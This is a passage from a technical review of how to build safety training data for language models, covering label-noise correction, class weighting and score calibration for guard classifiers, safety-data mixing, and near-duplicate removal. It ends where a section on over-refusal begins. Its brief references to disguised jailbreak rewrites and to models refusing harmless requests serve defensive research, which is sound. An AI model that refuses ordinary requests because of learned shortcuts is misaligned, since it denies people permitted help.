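| 10% | 93.42 | 95.76 |

Both models scored highest when 4% of the pairs were removed. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline at higher removal rates to the loss of rare borderline cases that help the model generalise. This is plausible, but the decline is under one point, and removing pairs at random changed the smaller model's score by more than that. The paper also reports two scores for the larger model at 8% removal, 95.95 in one table and 94.83 in another. The evidence that light, targeted removal helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that heavier removal hurts.

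The best amount of data to remove also varies. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% for methods that need the share set in advance, but in their tests on PKU-SafeRLHF one such method earned its highest reward at 10%. To guard against losing rare cases, a developer can count the proposed removals in each category of harm before deleting anything, and have people read a sample from any category that would lose an unusually high share of its examples.

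### Weighting labels during training

Instead of deciding before training which labels to trust, a developer can let the weights change as the model learns. RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, estimates the probability that each label is right. It combines the reliability $\eta$ of the person who gave the label with the probability $p$ that the current model assigns to the labelled preference:

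$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If a labeller is right 90% of the time and the model gives the labelled preference a 50% chance ($p = 0.5$), the label keeps a weight of 0.9. At 10%, the labeller's reliability and the model's estimate cancel out, so the weight is 0.5. At 2%, it falls to about 0.16. The opposite preference gets the remaining weight, so a label that the model rates as very unlikely is partly flipped. RE-PO then updates each labeller's reliability towards the average weight of that person's labels, and repeats both steps throughout training.

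On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral 7B, and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama 3 8B. It also helped on a dataset with 227 identified labellers, where it could estimate each person's reliability separately. Such estimates are another use for the individual judgements that many datasets discard.

The seven-point gain depended on starting every reliability at 0.9, a lucky or well-tuned setting. When Cao and colleagues tried 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 instead, the win rate was about 31%, a gain of only two to three points. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) later reported that RE-PO beat plain DPO in just 49.2% of comparisons, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored 60.5%.

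Cho and colleagues' alternative to RE-PO allows for ties, where neither answer deserves to win, as well as right and flipped labels. For ties, the loss discourages a large margin in favour of either answer. This suits safety data full of pairs with two harmful answers, though it can't teach the model a safe answer when the pair doesn't contain one. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, their method won 68.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, while RE-PO won 51.6%.

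Reversing suspect labels helped in their experiments, unlike in Yeh and Li's. Without reversal, the average win rate in one set of tests fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. Reversal may have worked better here because their method starts only after the model has trained for a while, and then reverses a label only in proportion to its confidence. The method identified flipped labels only moderately well. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gave a flipped pair a higher suspicion score than an untouched one about 73% of the time.

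All of these estimates come from the model being trained, which is a particular risk for safety. Cao and colleagues warn that if the model starts out badly misaligned, RE-PO may place high confidence in wrong labels. If the model already prefers a harmful answer, it will assign low confidence to a correct label that rejects that answer, and training will then give the label less weight. Their main tests measured helpfulness, so the results don't show how often this happens with harmful requests.

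SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, trains a reward model that scores one answer at a time. It relies less on the model's prediction for the single example, because it judges each label partly by the predictions for similar texts. At each update, the method matches a fixed share of the labelled examples with the model's predictions, favouring matches where the texts are close in meaning and the label is close to the predicted score. It leaves out the examples that match worst, whose labels conflict with the predictions for similar texts. Those examples have no effect on that update, but they can return later if the predictions change.

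SelectiveRM worked best when the share of data it matched was roughly one minus the error rate, so it too depends on an estimate of the noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF with artificially flipped labels, it reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best of the 15 other noise-handling methods.

Pan and colleagues also used the better reward model, which had a third less error, to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the answers. The better reward model made the assistants only slightly safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for Qwen and from 0.953 to 0.965 for Llama. The largest gain on any of the three benchmarks was about five points.

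Like the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, SelectiveRM assumes that similar texts deserve similar labels. Pan and colleagues accept that systematic errors can also satisfy this assumption. Contrast pairs violate it. For example, requests for help removing a wasp nest and hiding one in a neighbour's car are similar in wording but need opposite labels. If most of the similar examples are harmless, SelectiveRM may leave out the harmful one as a suspected error, and the model loses an example that would have taught it the difference.

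## Should rare harmful examples count for more in training?

Cleaning the labels leaves harmful examples as rare as before. When Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers to judge models' answers, only about 1,090 of their 29,710 training pairs were harmful. Developers can give these examples more weight in training, and the classifier will usually miss fewer harmful cases. It will also raise more false alarms, and wrong labels in the rare class will do more damage. This is worthwhile when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the "harmful" labels are reliable. Lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging harm has a similar effect, though, and is worth trying first.

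### Changing the balance

Classifier training usually minimizes cross-entropy loss. If the classifier assigns probability $p$ to an example's correct label, the loss on that example is $-\log p$. This is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The table shows how the common methods change a training set of 40 harmful and 960 harmless examples.

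| Method | Loss on each example | Effect on the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | $-\log p$ | 40 harmful against 960 harmless |
| Weighted loss | $-w \log p$ if harmful, $-\log p$ if harmless | With $w = 6$, the 40 count as 240 |
| Oversampling | $-\log p$ | Each harmful example appears six times, so 240 against 960 |
| Undersampling | $-\log p$ | Only 160 harmless examples stay, so 40 against 160 |
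| Focal loss | $-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$ | The numbers stay the same, but easy examples count for very little |

Weighting, oversampling and undersampling all raise the harmful share from 4% to 20%. Weighting and oversampling have the same average effect, but oversampling spreads the harmful examples more evenly through training. Developers update a model on small batches, and a random batch of eight contains no harmful example 74% of the time at a harmful share of 3.7%, compared with 17% of the time at a share of 20%. Undersampling makes training faster but leaves out 800 of the harmless examples.

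Focal loss, which was developed for detecting objects in images, reduces the loss on examples that the model already gets right, whatever their class. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strong the reduction is. Suppose that partway through training, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99% on 900 of the harmless examples, 60% on the other 60 harmless examples, and only 20% on the 40 harmful examples.

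| Share of the total loss | 900 easy harmless | 60 harder harmless | 40 missed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| Weighted loss, $w = 6$ | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | under 0.01% | 11% | 89% |

Weighting and focal loss have similar effects until the classifier learns to recognise the harmful examples. Focal loss then shrinks their contribution, as it does for any easy example, while weighting keeps multiplying it by six.

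### Wrong labels gain weight too

A weight on harmful examples applies to every example labelled "harmful", including those labelled wrongly. If 8 of the 40 "harmful" labels are mistakes, a weight of six makes those 8 count as much as 48 unweighted examples.

Giving harmful examples more weight does the most damage where labelling mistakes cluster. Suppose the training set includes 100 harmless questions about which wild mushrooms are poisonous, and labellers wrongly marked 15 of them "harmful". The classifier can't tell the 15 from the other 85, so it learns a score of about 0.15 for all of them and flags none at a threshold of 0.5. If examples labelled harmful get a weight of six, the 15 count as 90 against 85. The score rises to about 0.51, and the classifier flags all 100.

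In general, weighting tips a group of harmless requests over this threshold when the share of wrong labels in the group exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+w}$$

That is 14% for a weight of six, and only 1% for a weight of 100.

Focal loss has a related problem, because it treats mislabelled examples as hard ones. If the classifier is 90% sure that an example is harmless but the example is labelled "harmful", its loss under plain cross-entropy is about 22 times that of a correctly labelled example on which the classifier is equally confident. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, it is about 1,770 times as large.

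A developer who plans to give the rare class more weight should therefore have people recheck its labels first. This is feasible because the class is small: in Mishra and colleagues' training set, it would mean rereading about 1,090 pairs. The recheck wouldn't find harmful examples mislabelled as harmless, which lose influence relative to the examples given more weight.

### What a score means after the balance changes

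A classifier's score reflects both the text and how common harm was in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by how much more often such a text occurs among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Resampling changes only the starting odds, so a developer can undo its effect. If $s$ is the classifier's score, $\pi_{\text{train}}$ the harmful share in training and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ the share in real use, the corrected score $s'$ satisfies

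$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

Suppose a classifier was trained on data that was 20% harmful, but the real share is 3.7%. The odds of harm were 0.25 in the training data and are 0.038 in use, so the correction multiplies the classifier's odds by about 0.154. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which become 0.154, or a probability of about 0.13. A score of 0.80 becomes 0.38, and 0.99 becomes 0.94. A developer who wants to flag only texts more likely harmful than not should set the threshold on the uncorrected score at 0.87. For a weighted loss, the correction divides the odds by $w$.

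The formula holds only if the class share is all that differs between the training data and real traffic. If the harmful training examples are more blatant than those in real traffic, the corrected scores will still be wrong. Focal loss distorts scores in a way that no single factor can undo.

The correction never changes which of two texts scores higher, so it leaves AUPRC unchanged. It also makes no difference to a developer who picks the threshold on data with a realistic share of harmful examples, as Mishra and colleagues did. But many guard models output only "safe" or "unsafe", and most users take that as the verdict. For these models, the share of harmful examples in training in effect sets the threshold.

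A threshold chosen on unrepresentative data can make a classifier flag safe text as harmful. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier with five categories of harm. They first rescaled its scores and picked thresholds on part of a collection of 520 prompts, 505 of which involved crime and none of which was safe. The best threshold for crime was 0.025. With these settings, the classifier flagged crime in every safe text they tried. When they refitted on data that included about 870 safe texts, false alarms fell to 5.5% of safe texts, but the average F1 on the crime-heavy collection fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

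### Same starting model, opposite choices

Mishra and colleagues say that plain fine-tuning works poorly when only 3.6% of the examples are harmful. They tested it and five alternatives: weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share to 20%. Oversampling does this by repeating each harmful example about 6.5 times on average, and undersampling by discarding about 85% of the harmless examples.

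For each of five classifiers, they kept the method with the highest recall on held-out data and used F1 to settle near-ties.

| Classifier | Method kept | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.685 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.613 | 0.751 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.706 |
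| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain cross-entropy | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.683 |

The selection rule favours methods that give harmful examples more weight, because anything that raises the classifier's scores catches more harmful cases at a fixed threshold, even if the classifier is no better at telling the classes apart. Plain cross-entropy still won for DeBERTa, so none of the five alternatives can have raised that model's recall by much. The researchers published results only for the winning methods, so we can't tell how much each winner gained. We can't compare the methods across rows either, because the classifiers also differ.

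Chu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with TWGuard, their classifier for Taiwanese usage, even though they also started from Llama Guard 3. They trained TWGuard on one set that was 7.18% harmful and another that was half harmful, then tested both versions on 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts. The error counts below follow from their published rates.

| Training set | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | False alarms | Misses | AUPRC |
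|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% harmful | 1,168 | 15,099 | 1 | 8 | 0.970 |
| 50% harmful | 1,168 | 1,168 | 5 | 5 | 0.950 |

The 7.18% version had higher precision at most levels of recall, but it made only one fewer error in total (nine rather than ten), which could easily be due to chance.

The two training sets also differ in size. Both contain about the same number of harmful examples, so Chu and colleagues balanced the data by leaving out 92% of the harmless ones. Their result is some evidence that those harmless examples were useful, but it isn't evidence against weighting or oversampling, which would have kept them. A fairer test would train on all 16,267 examples and give each harmful one a weight of about 13. Mishra and colleagues' results are consistent with this interpretation, since undersampling was one of the methods that didn't perform best for any of their classifiers.

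The teams also had different goals. Chu and colleagues report from their own deployments that false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. False alarms matter even more when harmful prompts are rarer than in the test set. Labellers found that 0.23% of prompts in the Taiwanese assistant's logs were harmful. At that rate, based on the error counts above, about 53% of the first version's flags would be correct, compared with 19% of the second's. These figures are rough because they rest on a difference of four false alarms, but they show why a team serving ordinary users might accept three more misses.

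Górski and colleagues tested weighting more cleanly. They kept the training data fixed and changed only the weights, giving more weight to harmful examples in rarer categories. Average F1 rose slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914, on held-out data similar to the training set, but fell from 0.699 to 0.656 on the crime-heavy collection. That collection is weak evidence because it is small and lopsided, with only four vulgar prompts. But weighting also lowered F1 on two of four other Polish benchmarks, from 0.644 to 0.613 and from 0.562 to 0.511. It helped on one of the others and made almost no difference on the last. A developer who checks weighting only on data from the same sources as the training set, as Mishra and colleagues did, could miss this kind of loss.

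Their evidence for focal loss is weaker than it looks because most of the apparent benefit depends on four vulgar-language prompts. Replacing focal loss with plain cross-entropy lowered average F1 on the crime-heavy collection from 0.633 to 0.505. The average covers five categories, so the fall in F1 for vulgar language from 0.400 to zero accounts for 0.08 of the 0.128 drop.

### What builders chose

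Some developers have good reason to put recall first. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built classifiers to find harmful web text before a language model trained on it. The classifiers rate each text from 0 (safe) to 5. Nearly all web text scores 0, so the researchers multiplied the loss on every text that scored higher. They chose the multiplier for high recall and used 100 for their larger classifiers.

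That is an extreme setting. Their training mix included 9,000 toxic texts and 30,000 ordinary web texts. If all the ordinary texts scored 0, the toxic ones would carry about 97% of the weight. By the rule above, mislabelling one in a hundred similar harmless texts could then be enough to make the model treat the whole group as toxic.

But a false alarm does little harm in these researchers' case, because nobody is waiting for an answer and they had a language model rewrite much of the flagged text as educational material rather than simply deleting it. Giving harmful examples the same weight in a classifier that screens users' requests would make it block many harmless ones.

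For DT-Guard, Ant Group's safety classifier, Liu and colleagues set the mix of examples directly. From 1.12 million checked examples, they aimed for a ratio of 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline. They wanted enough harmful examples to learn from, enough safe ones to limit over-refusal and some borderline cases to teach the classifier about ambiguity. These aims are sensible, but the researchers didn't test other ratios, so it's unclear whether this ratio is best.

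If harm made up 3.7% of real traffic, a score of 0.50 from a classifier trained on that balance of safe and unsafe examples would mean a probability of harm of only about 0.05. DT-Guard outputs labels instead of scores, so users have no simple way to correct for this. The published tests are unlikely to reveal the problem because they include HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose prompts are all harmful and therefore do not penalise a classifier for flagging safe prompts.

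Liu and colleagues also gave extra weight to individual examples. They had the trained model classify each example three times, and in further training they repeated the ones it got wrong all three times. This raised average F1 only from 0.860 to 0.864. Preference training on examples that the model got right only some of the time brought a larger gain, from 0.864 to 0.878. Examples that a model always gets wrong are the most likely to be mislabelled, which is why Ilin and colleagues at Apple left out the hardest fifth of theirs.

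### When nobody has labelled the data

A developer must know which examples belong to the rare class to give them more weight. For tasks too hard for people to label reliably, researchers have tried to get the labels from the model itself. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods still work when one class is rare.

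One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Researchers ask the model a question, such as whether a series of computer commands is suspicious, and append "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another. They record the model's internal activity for both copies, then search for a direction in that activity along which the two copies get confident and opposite scores. They hope this direction separates true statements from false ones.

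Canavan and colleagues tried several such methods on command sequences that were either safe or malicious, with training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. With a balanced training set, contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75, even on a 70-billion-parameter model.

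Only one method did better, and it did not use the unbalanced data. The researchers trained it on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would carry over to the commands. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

Contrast-consistent search may fail on one-sided data because of a step before the search, which subtracts the average activity for all "Yes" copies and for all "No" copies to remove the effect of the word itself. If every sequence in the training set is safe, "Yes, it is suspicious" is always false and "No" is always true, so subtracting the averages also removes the difference between true and false.

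That can't be the whole explanation. In a similar test on maths problems, training only on correct solutions hurt the method, as expected, but training only on incorrect ones worked as well as balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising. They suggest rebalancing the training set with the model's own rough labels, but those labels may be least reliable for the rare cases that matter. If nobody can check the answers, a developer may not notice that the method has failed.

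### How much safety data does an assistant need?

Developers of assistant models have to decide how much safety data to mix in with everything else. Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so developers often add some examples of safe behaviour. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including maths, programming and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts, averaged over the seven tasks and three benchmarks.

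| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Chosen by DataRx, from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Chosen by DataRx, from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Aegis and BeaverTails are both public safety datasets, but adding Aegis data made all three models safer, while adding BeaverTails data made them less safe. Very few examples were enough to have either effect. On one maths task, adding safety data at 1%, or about 72 random examples from BeaverTails, raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 31% to 68%. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount for that task, more BeaverTails data made safety worse. A little Aegis data helped a lot, but adding more sometimes pushed the rate of unsafe answers back up.

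The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. The dataset contains both safe and unsafe answers, and they describe their baseline only as a random selection from it. If they didn't filter out the unsafe answers, they were training the models to comply with harmful requests, and more of that data would make things worse.

DataRx, their selection method, favours examples that the model currently gets wrong. It considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, and has the model answer each request. It then compares the model's answer with the dataset's refusal using the model's internal activity. The method averages this activity over 100 known refusals and over 100 harmful answers, and scores each answer by how much closer it is to the refusal average than to the harmful average. DataRx picks the examples where the dataset's refusal scores furthest above the model's answer.

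The comparison with the model's own answer seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues ranked examples only by how strongly the dataset's answer resembled a refusal, the models gave more unsafe answers in all six combinations of model and dataset. Restricting the choice to refusals also helped. A simpler method that takes equal numbers of refusals from each category of harm reduced Llama's rate of unsafe answers with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, though this was still worse than adding no safety data.

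That simpler method comes from Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added small sets of safety examples. They first sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, and added 50 of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then tested several ways of choosing among these refusals against random selection from the whole safety dataset, which also contained the other kinds of example. A separate model rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 4.

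| Examples added | Random choice | Refusals, equal numbers per category | Refusals most similar to each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues' headline result is that 0.05% more data reduced harmfulness by up to 41%. The 41% matches the fall in the harmfulness score from 2.37 without any safety examples to 1.39, but that took 100 extra examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. The result also comes from a single run, and the same method did worse with 150 examples than with 100. Taking equal numbers from each category, which the researchers repeated several times, reduced harmfulness by 33% with 100 examples, compared with 22% for random choice.

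Pham and colleagues also made BeaverTails useful by having a small OpenAI model rewrite the unsafe answers to its harmful requests as refusals, which produced about 3,000 new examples for roughly $0.70. At every size they tried, these examples reduced successful attacks more than a random selection of the dataset's safe answers did, so the harmful requests were evidently usable once they had suitable answers.

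Careful selection helped most with about 100 to 250 examples. With 500, random selection did nearly as well, and doubling the set to 1,000 lowered random selection's score only from 0.64 to 0.57. The larger sets also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

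## Which near-duplicate examples should be removed?

A request that appears many times in a training set gets unintended extra weight. Developers can usually delete exact copies that carry the same label. Near-copies need more care, because the software that finds them also flags requests that look alike but mean different things, and some repetition is useful.

### Where the copies come from

Red-teamers reuse attacks that worked. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, some crowdworkers changed a few words of a template each time. Language models also repeat patterns when they write examples. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) warns that generated safety data often phrases safe requests as questions and harmful ones as commands.

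New datasets also reuse examples from old ones. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public datasets. According to its list of sources, five of the 18 drew on the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues published, and a sixth drew on one of those five. These six supplied about 45% of the pool. After the researchers removed near-duplicates and anything close to their test questions, 40,961 requests (7.7%) were left.

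Pairing answers can multiply the copies further. BeaverTails repeats many prompts with different answers. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, paired every safe answer with every unsafe answer to the same prompt. A prompt with one of each yields one training pair, while a prompt with four of each yields 16.

### How software finds them

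**Exact hashing** turns each text into a short code, so that identical texts get identical codes. It is fast and almost never matches texts that differ, but it misses near-duplicates that differ by even one letter. Sometimes it is enough to find most of the overlap. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts overlapped with a safety training corpus, 185 of them exactly, and dropped them from the test. But exact hashing would find no duplicates among the 200 harmful questions in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, although 38 of them are redundant by a looser measure.

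**MinHash** catches small edits. It breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A pool the size of Wang and colleagues' contains about 140 billion pairs of texts. MinHash avoids comparing them all by assigning each sequence a random number and keeping only the smallest number in each text. The smallest number across both texts is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, and both texts have it only if they share that sequence. The probability that their smallest numbers match is therefore $J$. Repeating this with new random numbers gives a good estimate of $J$, and the software only has to compare texts that match several times. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023),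 a survey, describes hashing of word sequences as the most common way to remove duplicates from pretraining data. But a paraphrase shares few sequences with the original, so MinHash misses it.

**TF-IDF similarity** ignores word order and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It catches a request with rearranged clauses, but not one rewritten with synonyms.

**Embedding similarity** is the loosest of the four. It compares texts by meaning, as the label-checking algorithm of Zhu and colleagues does, so it catches paraphrases. But it also tends to score two requests on the same subject as similar even when one is harmful and the other isn't.

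A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another. Wang and colleagues treated requests as duplicates at a similarity of 0.7. *CREDENCE* (2026), which looks for repeated factual claims, uses 0.92 with a different model. With that model, "X said Y" and "According to X, Y" score between about 0.93 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.95 would miss this simple rewording. The safest way to choose a threshold is to read some pairs that score above and below it.

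### One cluster, two thresholds

Suppose a training set contains the request "Write a threatening note to my neighbour about his barking dog" and the four requests in the table below. The third column shows each one's Jaccard similarity to the original, calculated on pairs of adjacent words. The embedding scores are invented.

| Request | Label | Word overlap | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
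| Please write a threatening note to my neighbour about his barking dog | harmful | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Write a threatening note to my neighbour about her barking dog | harmful | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Write a friendly note to my neighbour about his barking dog | harmless | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Draft a menacing letter to the man next door, whose dog never stops barking | harmful | 0 | 0.88 |

Exact hashing misses all four. At a word-overlap threshold of 0.8, the filter deletes only the "please" version. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 also deletes the "her" version, but it deletes the friendly note too, because changing "threatening" to "friendly" alters as many word pairs as changing "his" to "her". TF-IDF would probably separate the "her" version from the friendly note, because it gives little weight to common words such as pronouns.

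With embeddings, a threshold of 0.95 deletes the "please" and "her" versions and keeps the other two. Lowering it to 0.85 deletes the menacing letter, but again also deletes the friendly note. On these scores, no threshold deletes the letter and keeps the note.

### What repetition does to training

If 24 of 500 examples make the same request, that request takes up 4.8% of every pass through the data, compared with 0.2% for a request that appears once. Its share of the training signal also starts at about 4.8%, then shrinks as the model learns to handle it. Balancing the categories of harm doesn't remove this repetition. Liu and colleagues sampled their data to stop the most common risks from dominating, but a category of the right size can still consist of a few requests repeated many times.

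Repetition also makes wrong labels harder to find. If a labeller misjudged the request, many of the copies probably have the same wrong label. To find errors, Markov and colleagues trained one model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half. With 24 copies, both halves contain the mistake, so both models learn it and neither flags it. An algorithm that compares each label with those of similar texts misses it too. Developers should therefore group near-duplicates before they check labels.

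Repeating data evenly may do less harm, but it may also do little good. *Similar Models Learn Differently* added a safety corpus of 219 million tokens (pieces of words) to the last stretch of a model's pretraining, repeating it to reach 500 million tokens. A single pass through the corpus produced most of the same effect on later refusals.

### What repetition does to test scores

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. If they choose a fifth of the examples at random, a cluster of 24 near-duplicates has a 99.5% chance of ending up in both the training and test sets, and the test then partly measures memorization. Suppose a third of the test items have a close copy in the training set. A classifier that gets all of those right, but only 70% of the rest, scores 80% overall.

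*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) recommends removing duplicates before splitting the data. Developers can also keep every copy and assign each cluster of near-duplicates to a single split. A loose similarity threshold is safer for grouping than for deletion, because grouping a friendly note with a similarly worded threatening one loses no data.

Near-duplicates within a test set cause one success or failure to be counted several times. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set are near-identical to another request in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95, while 16% of HarmBench is duplicated at a threshold of 0.85.

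These repeats make a score look more precise than it is. *FUSE* counts its 200 questions as 162 distinct ones and concludes that a confidence interval that ignores the repeats is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}$, or 1.11. This correction may be too small, because some of the clusters are large. The biggest has 12 questions, which together move the average 12 times as much as a single question does. If a model always treated every question in a cluster the same way, the effective number of questions would be

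$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2} = \frac{200^2}{486} \approx 82$$

where $m_i$ is the size of cluster $i$. The interval would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The true factor depends on how similarly the model treats questions within a cluster.

Training and test examples that share a source aren't independent, even after copies are removed. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Their AUROC was 0.996 with random splits, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Copied malicious prompts can't explain the drop, because the only exact duplicates across datasets were benign. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising the source, and a separate model identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time.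 Holding out a dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others, so developers need to remove copies as well as hold out datasets.

### What removal deletes

Losing one half of a contrast pair, such as the friendly note, is the most serious loss because these pairs teach a model that the subject alone doesn't make a request harmful. Wang and colleagues avoided this by removing duplicates from their harmful requests before adding 915 harmless ones written to resemble them. An embedding filter run on the combined data could have deleted many of the harmless requests.

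Removing near-duplicates can also delete disguised versions of a request, which are often worth keeping. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a training set for which language models rewrote plain harmful requests as disguised ones. The researchers filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or become low-risk, and paired the rest with the refusals written for the plain versions. A model trained only on WildJailbreak's plain requests, harmful and harmless, failed on 43.7% of a separate set of attacks written by people. Adding the disguised requests cut this to 14.0%, though some of those were harmless, so the disguised harmful requests may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, a filter that treated every disguised request as a copy would have removed useful training data.

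Deleting copies also removes evidence of how often people make a request. If 24 users independently asked for the threatening note, the request is common and a classifier should handle it well, but if one crowdworker wrote all 24 to finish faster, the count is little evidence of what real users ask for. Developers can preserve this information by recording the number of copies and the source of each before deleting any. They should also recheck the balance of classes afterwards. The duplicates across Fomin's datasets made up 10.5% of the data and were all benign, so removing them would raise the malicious share from 47% to around 50%.

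Removing near-duplicates can reveal that a category has very few distinct examples. To build *SORRY-Bench*, a test with ten requests in each of 44 categories, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) combined ten earlier datasets. Fraud appeared nearly three times as often as self-harm in the combined data. After filtering and removing duplicates, many categories had too few requests left, so the researchers wrote new ones. Only 26 of the final 440 requests are identical to earlier items.

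### Keeping some of the copies

The simplest safeguard is to compare requests only with others that have the same label, so that the filter never compares the friendly note with the threatening one. Searching for near-duplicates with opposite labels still helps, but people should review the results, because each pair is either a useful contrast or a labelling error.

Among examples with the same label, a developer can cap the size of each cluster or give each copy less weight. Weighting each copy in a cluster of n by 1/√n gives the cluster a total weight of √n, much like the sampling rule in OpenAI's moderation system. The table shows the effect on 24 copies among 476 requests that appear once.

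| Treatment | The cluster counts as | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 24 | 24 examples | 4.8% |
| Cap at five | 5 examples | 1.0% |
| Square-root weights | 4.9 examples | 1.0% |
| Keep one | 1 example | 0.2% |

Capping this cluster of 24 wordings at five examples gives it almost the same influence as weighting it. Weighting keeps every wording and lets more common requests count for more, so a cluster of 100 would count as ten examples. The cap would count both clusters as five, but training would take less compute.

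There is little evidence that square-root weights improve results. When Fomin applied them to whole datasets, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by half a percentage point, and it fell by one point when all datasets were weighted equally. Results might differ for clusters of near-duplicates, because datasets differ in much more than how often they repeat a request.

Tasawong and colleagues used a different rule to remove examples. They built a crude classifier based only on which words a text contains, then repeatedly deleted the 0.2% of examples that it labelled correctly with the most confidence. This reduced their data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. They call the method deduplication, but it removes easy examples, so it may delete a unique request that contains one telltale word and keep 24 copies of a subtler request. They also added paraphrases, pairing several wordings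 of a prompt with the same answer so that the classifier trained on this data would rely less on wording.

No published experiment seems to have compared models trained on the same safety data with and without near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested the effects of their reasoning traces and quality scores, but not of their duplicate filter. The closest comparison is in *Primus* (2025), which studied cybersecurity texts for pretraining. Removing duplicates reduced 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, and a model trained on what remained did better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on a sample of the same size with the duplicates left in. This suggests that varied text helps a model more than repeated text when the amount of training is fixed. The researchers didn't train on all 1.21 billion tokens, so the result doesn't show whether deleting copies is better than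 keeping everything.

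## Why do models trained on extreme requests refuse harmless ones?

A safety training set can teach a model to refuse harmless requests even if its labels are correct and it contains no near-duplicates. This happens when alarming words appear only in the harmful examples. The model can then fit the data perfectly by refusing every request that contains those words.

### A shortcut in four rows

Suppose a developer trains a model on four requests.

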